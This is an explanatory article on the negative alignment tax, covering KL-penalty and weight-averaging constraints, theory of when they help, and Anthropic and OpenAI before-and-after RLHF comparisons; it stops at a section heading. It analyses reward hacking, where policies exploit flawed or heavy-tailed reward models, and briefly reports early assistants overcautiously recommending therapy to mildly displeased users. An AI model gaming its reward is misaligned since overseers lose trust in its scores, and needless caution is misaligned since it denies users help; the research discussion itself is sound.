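# When Staying Close to an Aligned Reference Model Improves Capability: The Evidence for a Negative Alignment Tax

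## What a negative alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is what developers give up to make an AI model behave as people want it to. The term usually refers to lost capability. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may become slightly worse at mathematics or translation. The tax is negative when the step that improves the model's behaviour also makes it more capable. In some reported cases, researchers kept the model close to a second, fixed model during training, or blended the two afterwards, and the resulting model scored higher than one trained without this restraint.

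Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge but few of the habits of an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pre-trained model that completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then goes on to plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it assigns probabilities to the possible answers to any prompt.

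### The tax and its kinds

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in language models by giving them the same tests with and without an alignment prompt. They worried that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models", but headed the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because alignment could either lower or raise performance. Some early papers accordingly call a negative tax an alignment bonus.

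In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is the drop in a capability score from the unaligned pre-trained model to the more aligned model. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and human labelling that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3. Leike also proposes measuring the performance tax in extra computing power. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the old score, the tax is 100%.

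The discussion below covers only the performance tax, which is usually expected to be positive. For instance, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which moved the alignment work into pre-training, reports a fall of 2 to 4 percentage points in average benchmark performance. Some recent papers include a cause in their definition of the tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) equates it with the forgetting of general abilities during safety training. Forgetting may well explain most losses, but this definition assumes a cause that the cases of negative tax leave open.

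### Two ways to stay close

The first way is a penalty during training. The policy π trains to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer the policy π generates, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. E is the average over prompts and answers. π₀ is the reference model, whose parameters stay fixed. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. For a given prompt, the divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy gives each answer the same probability as the reference model does.

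In an invented example, a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and training pushes the policy to give the first one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the change raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With β at 0.5, the penalty is about 0.18, which is less than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the policy scores better overall. With β at 2, the penalty is about 0.74, which is more than the gain, so the policy would have scored better by matching the reference model. Because the divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers, the penalty is largest when the policy comes to favour an answer the reference model would almost never give.

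A KL penalty can also be used in training without a reward. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds one to supervised fine-tuning, and setting the penalty's weight, β, to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. In comparisons of this kind, "unconstrained training" means a run with β at zero.

The second way, weight averaging, comes after training is over. It builds a new model from the parameters of two existing ones:

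θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

θ₀ is the full list of the reference model's parameters, the numbers with which the network computes. θ is the same list after training, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the formula returns the reference model and at α = 1 the trained one. A parameter that training moved from 0.20 to 0.60 becomes 0.30 when α is 0.25. A network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters, so a blend of parameters need not behave like a blend of the two models' answers. Someone has to test several values of α to find out where capability peaks. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites earlier work in which the tax behaved like forgetting and averaging reduced it.

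Neither restraint would ordinarily be expected to help, because a model that can't move far from its reference may not learn much. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) finds that a KL penalty significantly hinders the learning of harmless tasks that differ from what the model already expects. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied the strength of the penalty for two families of 7-billion-parameter models, using direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Performance generally improved as the penalty was weakened, until it became too weak, so a small penalty worked best.

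### Better than what?

In an invented example, a starting model scores 60 on a set of capability tests. Its developers train it without a constraint, and its score drops to 54. They repeat the training from the same starting model with a KL penalty, and the score drops only to 58. The constraint produces a gain of 4 points relative to unconstrained training, but the whole procedure produces a loss of 2 points relative to the starting model. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can mislead readers about whether the alignment tax is positive or negative.

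*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pre-trained model's score minus its score after safety training. If the starting model in the example is a pre-trained one, the constrained model's tax is 60 − 58 = 2, which is still positive. The constraint usefully reduces the tax from 6 to 2, but the tax would be negative only if the constrained model scored above 60.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to align its model at all should compare the aligned model with the starting model. But if the company will train the model anyway, say to make it better at programming, and is deciding whether to keep it close to a well-behaved reference during training, then the constraint is the alignment step and the alternative is the model that scores 54. In that case, it is fair to call the 4 points a negative tax on that step.

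An alignment tax can be measured from different starting models. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measures from the SFT checkpoint, the saved model that supervised fine-tuning produced, while Leike measures from the pre-trained model. This choice can greatly affect the result, because a pre-trained model often fails to answer in the form a test requires, so almost any instruction training will look like a gain in ability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF as an example, arguing that it made models less toxic and that the leading laboratories adopted it because it also made the models better at tasks. That argument compares the whole RLHF procedure with a pre-trained model, so it doesn't show how much the KL penalty within RLHF contributed.

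A constrained model may also have kept its abilities because it absorbed less of the safety training, in which case it is less aligned too. With averaging, for example, as α approaches zero, the capability loss disappears along with everything the model learned from the training. Canale therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety level. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B appeared to have a low alignment tax in several languages other than English because its safety mechanisms were failing to engage in those languages. A capability score is thus hard to interpret without a safety score, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also calls for measuring the two together.

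### What "aligned reference" can mean

The reference model in these experiments is usually an earlier version of the policy. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), RLHF almost always anchors the policy to the initial SFT model. Such a checkpoint follows instructions and writes fluently, and people may call it aligned because it already behaves as they want, even though it may never have been trained to refuse harmful requests.

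Other experiments use a model of human behaviour fitted to records of what people did in some setting, such as their moves in a game. A policy that stays close to this model behaves in ways human partners can recognize. But people deceive and make mistakes, and a faithful model of them will do the same.

Only the safety-trained model among these reference models is aligned in the safety sense. *Two to Tango* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning such a model on new tasks, and one variant measures the KL divergence from the safety-trained starting point on a pool of safety-sensitive prompts. The categories overlap in practice, since a general instruction-tuning set can include some refusals. Still, a gain from anchoring to an SFT checkpoint is evidence that a competent reference helps, and a claim about safety requires further argument.

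### Three explanations and a test

The most mundane explanation for a gain is regularization, meaning techniques that stop a model from fitting its training signal too closely. Training on a narrow task or a flawed reward damages abilities the model already had, and keeping the model close to the reference limits the damage. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting of old tasks closely tracked the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). If regularization explains the entire gain, an equally capable reference model with no safety training should produce the same gain.

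The gain may also be a benchmark artifact, a change in the score without a change in ability. Yuan's experiments include an apparent loss of this kind. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings, and partway through training its accuracy at extracting a filing's details appeared to fall to 62%, averaged over eight runs. The scorer required an exact match. Once it accepted "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer, accuracy was 99%. Under the strict scorer, a constraint that only preserved the original wording would have appeared to raise accuracy by 37 points. If a gain is an artifact, it should disappear when the scorer judges content and ignores form.

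The third possibility, shared structure, would matter most for AI safety. It holds that some of the internal features that make a model safe also make it competent, so preserving its safety helps preserve its competence. Yuan cites a geometric version by Young, which treats the tax as the projection of a "safety direction" onto the part of the model's internal space that carries capability. Moving along the safety direction leaves capability unchanged if the two are perpendicular. Otherwise capability changes too, and that change could be a gain. Shared structure predicts that a safety-trained reference will produce a larger gain than an equally capable reference without safety training.

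The regularization and shared-structure explanations therefore predict different results when the experimenter changes the reference, so a reference-swap test can help distinguish them. The experimenter prepares two reference models that differ only in their safety training, then runs the same further training from each twice, once with the constraint and once without, keeping the data and β the same. For each reference, the experimenter subtracts the unconstrained score from the constrained one, because safety training may itself have changed capability and given the two references different starting scores. Suppose the constraint adds 4 points with the safety-trained reference. If it also adds 4 with the other, regularization is enough to explain the result. If it adds only 1, the other 3 points depend on something that safety training put into the model.

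A suitable pair of reference models is hard to find. Released models seldom come with an otherwise identical version that had no safety training. The usual substitute is to remove the internal direction that drives refusals from a finished model, but this may leave other effects of the safety training in place. Yoon and colleagues trained a closer match. Starting from the pre-trained model Qwen3-8B-Base, they fine-tuned two checkpoints on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other on 20,000 safety examples. They used the pair to measure what speakers of different languages lose from safety training, but it is also nearly suitable for a reference swap. The remaining problem is that the safety examples were all in English, while the ordinary ones were spread over six languages. An experimenter who swapped these checkpoints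 and found a difference would still have to show that it came from the safety training and not from the extra English.

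## What theory says about why a constraint could help

Regularization has the most complete theory of the three explanations because the KL objective has an exact solution. We can use it to work out when a penalty should raise a model's real performance and when it should only hold the model back. The solution doesn't cover weight averaging, where the leading explanation is the variety of features in the two models.

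### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y. The objective is then a sum over answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π₀(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so the reward and the reference term combine:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) are not yet probabilities, because they don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

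π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The best policy is therefore π*. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof.

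Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence to give an updated (posterior) belief. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes two replies equally often, and they are inoffensive with probability 0.9 and 0.3. With β at 1, the best policy writes them 75% and 25% of the time. If we learn that the reference model wrote an inoffensive reply, Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for which of the two it was.

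On this view, the reward is only one piece of evidence about an answer. The reference model's probabilities are another, based on everything the model learned earlier, and β sets how much reward it takes to override them.

### An example with three answers

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers. The good answer has a true value of 1 and the reward model correctly scores it 1. The poor answer has a true value of 0 and a score of 0. The third answer is an exploit: it is worthless, but a flaw in the reward model gives it a score of 2. The reference model gives the good answer 30% of the time, the poor one 69% and the exploit 1%. The formula then yields these policies:

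| Policy | Good | Poor | Exploit | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average reward continues to rise down the table, while the true value rises to about 0.64 and then collapses. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, gives a formula that explains the collapse. At the optimum, the odds between two answers are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). The reference model gives the exploit one-thirtieth as often as the good answer. With β at 1, the multiplier is 2.7, so the exploit stays rare. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is 148, and the exploit becomes about five times as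 common as the good answer.

The policy at β = 0.5 scores higher than both the untrained reference model (0.30) and the unconstrained policy (0), so the tax is negative by either comparison. The penalty explains only the improvement over the unconstrained policy, because the improvement over the reference model comes from the reward.

If the reward model were repaired so that it scored the exploit 0, training without a penalty would reach a true value of 1, while a penalty with β at 0.5 would hold the policy to 0.76. The penalty helped earlier only because the reward was wrong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly reports that policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but that the penalty was unnecessary with a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

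### What the reference model has to be like

The formula has no term for safety. The 69% of poor answers could be rude or contain dangerous instructions, and the result would be the same as long as the reward model scored them 0. The reference model does have to produce the exploit rarely. If its exploit rate were 10% instead of 1%, with the share of poor answers reduced to match, the highest true value at any setting of β would fall from 0.64 to 0.38. At a rate of 0.01%, it would rise to 0.95.

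Safety training could raise or lower the exploit rate. A model that has learned not to flatter its users would be a better anchor against a reward model that overrates flattery, but one that has learned to hedge every statement would be a worse anchor if the reward model overrates hedging. This complicates the reference-swap test, because two reference models with different safety training can produce different gains even if regularization explains everything. An experimenter should therefore also measure how often each one produces the answers that the reward model overrates.

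The formula also describes only where training would end if it found the best policy, and real training may stop somewhere else. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* when they periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy and continued training. In theory, i rounds should end at the same policy as one run with the penalty weakened to β/i. (In the example above, two rounds at β = 1 would end at the β = 0.5 policy.) They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. For a 1-billion-parameter model, no fixed value of β did as well as the resets, which raised the share of summaries judged better than a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three models also improved, and the last stayed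 about the same.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Long training between resets led to flatter regions, where small changes in the parameters barely change the reward, and the reward model was more accurate there. A measured benefit from a KL penalty may therefore come partly from its effects on the course of training, which the closed-form solution leaves out.

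### Variety and faster learning

A KL penalty could help even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues observe that without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. They call this distribution collapse and cite reports of less fluent, more repetitive text from translation, summarization and dialogue systems. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

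Whether lost variety counts as lost capability depends on the test. A model that always gives the best answer gets full marks on a test that takes one answer per question. If the test allows several attempts at a hard problem, variety gives the model more chances to find a solution. The same penalty could therefore raise the score on one benchmark but not on another.

A KL penalty could also help by reducing the amount of data needed for learning. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that, with the penalty, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best achievable penalized score can grow in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in standard results without a penalty. Cutting the error by a factor of ten would then take ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much. The proof assumes that the reference model already gives reasonable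 probability to the answers that matter, but *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops algorithms that don't need this assumption. In either case, reaching the best penalized score sooner is useful only if the policy that achieves it is a good one, which depends on the quality of the reward and the reference model.

### When the penalty fails

The exploit in the example had a score of 2, and a sensible β could contain it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors in the reward can be enormous. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When X is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model,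 while being no more useful than that model.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability that one of the reference model's answers earns a reward above x is 1/x³. A new policy raises the share of answers above a threshold of 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, without changing the relative probabilities of answers on either side of the threshold. The average reward rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If the threshold is instead 1,000,000 and the policy raises the share above it to one in 100,000, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. Raising the threshold further, with the same gain in average reward, brings the divergence as close to zero as we like. If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy has gained almost nothing of value, since nearly all its answers are the same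 as before.

This doesn't work with a light tail. If the probability of a reward above x were e⁻ˣ, the same two changes would each produce a KL divergence of about 10. The closed-form solution also fails under heavy tails, because the total Z becomes infinite. A real language model has a finite number of possible answers, so its Z is finite, but a few extreme answers can still account for most of it.

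Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition, and the three-answer example violates it. The error in that example is small in absolute terms but falls entirely on a worthless answer, which is enough to ruin the policy at β = 0.2. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under heavy optimization.

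They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Its scores on strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with extreme scores found nothing dangerous. Using the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 units of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as they are for a trading agent rewarded with its profits.

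Even with heavy tails, only some high-scoring policies are bad, and training determines which policy a developer gets. Still, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with flawed rewards. If they are right, a negative tax in an RLHF experiment also depends on the reward model's errors being tolerable.

A different measure of distance would remove part of the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the calculation above, the change that had a KL divergence of 0.0003 would have a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 18. The paper proves that limiting this divergence caps the rise in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. However,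 the cap applies to the proxy reward, and a policy can stay under it without actually being any better.

The argument can also fail because of the reference model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference that predicts what a trusted person would do. Staying close to this predictor doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the predictor can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. A policy that also takes the action with probability 0.001 matches the predictor perfectly, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

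Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations unlike anything in the predictor's training data. In these situations, an ideal Bayesian predictor must still assign some probability to many behaviours, especially simple ones. They prove that some policy can then earn close to the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the predictor stays below a limit. This limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the new situation, and it rises extremely slowly with more training data. Real networks only approximate such a predictor, but when Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, the result was bad but not catastrophic, which is consistent with the theory. In the three-answer example, a reference model's exploit rate may be 1% on familiar prompts and much higher on strange ones. Experiments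 that use a model of human behaviour as the anchor are most at risk of this problem.

### Safety and capability as directions

None of this needs safety and competence to have anything in common. The shared-structure explanation does, and Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric theory of it. At each layer a language model represents a text as a list of d numbers, which we can picture as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, v, and a capability such as mathematics to another, c, both of length 1. Alignment training moves the representations by a step δ. The gain in safety is the part of the step that lies along v, and the change in capability is the part along c:

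ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

The KL penalty enters as a budget, B, on the length of the step. If α is the angle between the two directions (here an angle, not the fraction used in weight averaging), the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

This Pareto frontier is part of an ellipse. When the directions are at right angles it becomes part of a circle.

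Young then defines a tax rate, τ, as the squared length of v's projection onto the span of the capability directions. With a single capability, τ = cos²α. Young reads τ = 0 as no tax and τ = 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability.

This reading can't be right in general. With a budget of 1, a full step along the safety direction gives ΔS = 1 and ΔC = cos α, so capability changes by +0.5 if α is 60° and by −0.5 if α is 120°. Both points lie on the frontier, and τ is 0.25 in both cases because squaring the projection removes its sign. We therefore can't tell a tax from a bonus using τ alone.

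The paper's account of α = 0, where the two directions coincide, has the same difficulty. At that angle the frontier equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young instead describes the trade-off there as unavoidable, with each gain in safety reducing capability by nearly as much. The one-for-one loss occurs at 180°, where τ is also 1 but ΔS = −ΔC.

τ correctly measures how much safety can be gained without changing capability, which is B√(1 − τ), or about 0.87 at both 60° and 120°. Predicting a negative tax requires cos α itself, including its sign, for each capability separately.

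The paper's corollary on negative taxes does keep the sign. It fixes a desired change in capability and gives the largest safety gain possible within the remaining budget. At 60°, increasing the required capability gain from 0 to 0.1 raises the largest possible safety gain from 0.87 to 0.91. At 120°, the same increase lowers it to 0.81. So when the angle is acute, improving capability can make a larger safety gain possible.

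In this theory, a tighter KL penalty cannot create a capability gain, because it only shortens the step. Halving the budget halves the capability lost from a pure safety step at 120° and halves the capability gained at 60°. Anchoring to a safety-trained model could help only if later training pushes the model back against the safety direction. At 60°, a full push of that kind lowers capability by 0.5, which a constraint could prevent, but at 120° it raises capability by 0.5, which the constraint would also prevent. The shared-structure explanation therefore requires an acute angle, and only measurements inside real models can establish whether the angle is acute.

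Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with the size of the model, by splitting it into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

τ₀ comes from capabilities that inherently overlap with safety. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation. R(d) comes from unrelated features that crowd together because the space has too few dimensions. If their directions are random, R(d) is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by d: with 100 of them, 0.025 in a space of 4,000 dimensions and half that in one of 8,000. Larger models should then lose the accidental overlap and keep the inherent one, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

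The missing sign also matters for accidental overlap. A random direction is as likely to lie at 60° to the safety direction as at 120°, so accidental overlap should help some capabilities and harm others, with no loss on average. For the same reason, τ₀, which Young calls the irreducible tax, could just as well be a permanent gain.

The theory depends on safety and each capability being straight directions in the model's internal space, and on training taking small steps. Over longer distances, the KL penalty no longer acts as a simple limit on step length, and the directions themselves may change. The scaling prediction also assumes that these directions are packed randomly, although real models learn structured representations, and Young leaves testing the prediction to future work. Young shows that the geometry can fit five earlier findings, including the success of model averaging, but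 describes the fit as retrospective and does not count it as evidence. Any theory with an adjustable parameter ranging from full trade-off to full independence would fit these findings equally well.

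## Assistants compared before and after alignment training

The most direct way to measure an alignment tax is to test a model before and after alignment training. Anthropic and OpenAI published such comparisons in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic's large models mostly improved, while OpenAI's did worse on several standard tests. Studies of newer reasoning models have usually found losses too.

### Prompting and context distillation

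Askell and colleagues at Anthropic first tested a prompt, which involved no training. They wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each test question. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Two of the tests required short Python programs, and for these Askell and colleagues used models with extra training on code. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. The researchers think the long prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though changing the question's layout affected scores much more.

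A prompt of this length takes up space and computing time whenever the model runs. Askell and colleagues therefore also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they call context distillation. It minimizes

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The model learns to match an aligned reference, namely the original model with the prompt in view, and there is no reward to pull it elsewhere. If matching a well-behaved reference were enough to raise capability, the effect might show up here, but the distilled models also scored slightly lower on Lambada. Askell and colleagues reported the programming gains only for prompting. Since prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, it must have brought out ability that the large models already had.

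### RLHF at seven model sizes

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to context-distilled models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers talked with the models and compared two replies at each turn. In some conversations they picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

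Bai and colleagues compared the alignment-trained models with the original language models on seven tests. When the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot testing), the two largest models improved on six of them: Lambada, the multiple-choice tests MMLU, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science questions. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters generally scored lower after alignment training.

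When the prompt contained worked examples (few-shot testing), the large models scored about the same with and without RLHF. Much of the zero-shot gain may therefore have come from learning what kind of answer a question calls for, which worked examples also show.

The programming results are similar. Bai and colleagues took models with extra training on Python and applied RLHF with conversations that contained very little code. Small models got worse at HumanEval, where models write functions that must pass a set of tests, and large models got better. The 52-billion-parameter model improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or 100. The gain at 100 attempts is a little surprising, because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which ought to make extra attempts less useful. But giving the original model a prompt with a few coding examples worked slightly better than RLHF, and RLHF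 had no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code.

The trend with size is hard to interpret. Almost all the human comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on few replies like those a small model writes. Small models may have done badly partly because the reward model scored their replies less accurately.

The KL penalty probably had little to do with the gains. Bai and colleagues write that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary." They set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 52.5% of the time.

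They also trained helpful-only models, using RLHF without the harmlessness data. Comparing these with the standard models comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only models, which were also far easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. Some early versions of the standard models were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. RLHF as a whole improved the large models' benchmark scores, but its harmlessness component made them less helpful.

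This conflict seems to weaken as models grow. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reward models, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for the one with 52 billion. They still expect caution to reduce performance somewhat.

### InstructGPT's losses

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then ran RLHF with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, which worried them because such losses give developers a reason to use unaligned models.

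To remedy this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pre-training into RLHF, so the model also practised predicting text of the kind GPT-3 had originally learned from. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and human raters preferred the largest one to GPT-3 85% of the time. The table gives the reported few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pre-training mixed in |
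|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a statement follows from a text) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a text) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| SQuADv2 (finding an answer in a text) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a text) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

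RLHF alone lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Mixing pre-training into RLHF recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of that on translation, and raised scores on HellaSwag, RTE and QuAC above GPT-3's. The recovery was less complete in zero-shot testing, where the DROP score reached only 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

Mixing pre-training data into RLHF also keeps a model near its starting point, and here it made the model more capable than RLHF without it. But the data came from the ordinary pre-training mixture, so the benefit can't have come from an aligned reference.

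Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pre-training mix, they raised the coefficient as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Results were similar whether they anchored the policy to GPT-3 or to the fine-tuned model.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" concludes that pre-training data is critical for fixing the drops in performance on public NLP benchmarks. A likely reason is that the KL penalty measures divergence only on the prompts used in RLHF, which came from OpenAI's customers. A policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still change its behaviour on a passage from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. Pre-training data covers a much wider range of text.

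### Why Anthropic found gains and OpenAI found losses

Bai and colleagues found a tax only in their smaller models, but model size doesn't explain OpenAI's results. On few-shot SQuADv2, RLHF without the pre-training mix lowered the score by 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 at 6 billion and 18 at 175 billion. The largest model also lost the most on DROP and translation.

The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference either. Both teams fitted their reward models so that a difference in reward represents the log-odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other, so their KL coefficients are roughly comparable. OpenAI's models had the losses even though its usual coefficient, 0.02, was 20 times Anthropic's.

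The choice of tests probably matters more. OpenAI's largest losses were on translation and reading comprehension, where the model writes an answer and a program compares it with a reference text, so a correct answer in a chatty style can lose points. Five of Anthropic's seven tests were multiple-choice, and RLHF didn't help on TriviaQA, which was one of the other two. But the choice of tests can't be the whole explanation, because the two teams got different results on HellaSwag. In zero-shot testing, RLHF without the pre-training mix lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model from 78.1 to 74.3, while Anthropic's large models improved.

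The training also differed. Bai and colleagues began RLHF from a model distilled from a prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned on human-written answers, and some of the drop in scores occurred at that stage. GPT-3's zero-shot DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after fine-tuning and then to 13.1 after RLHF, but on SQuADv2 most of the drop came from RLHF. The reward models may have mattered too. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters and Anthropic's had up to 52 billion, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

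### Safety training in reasoning models

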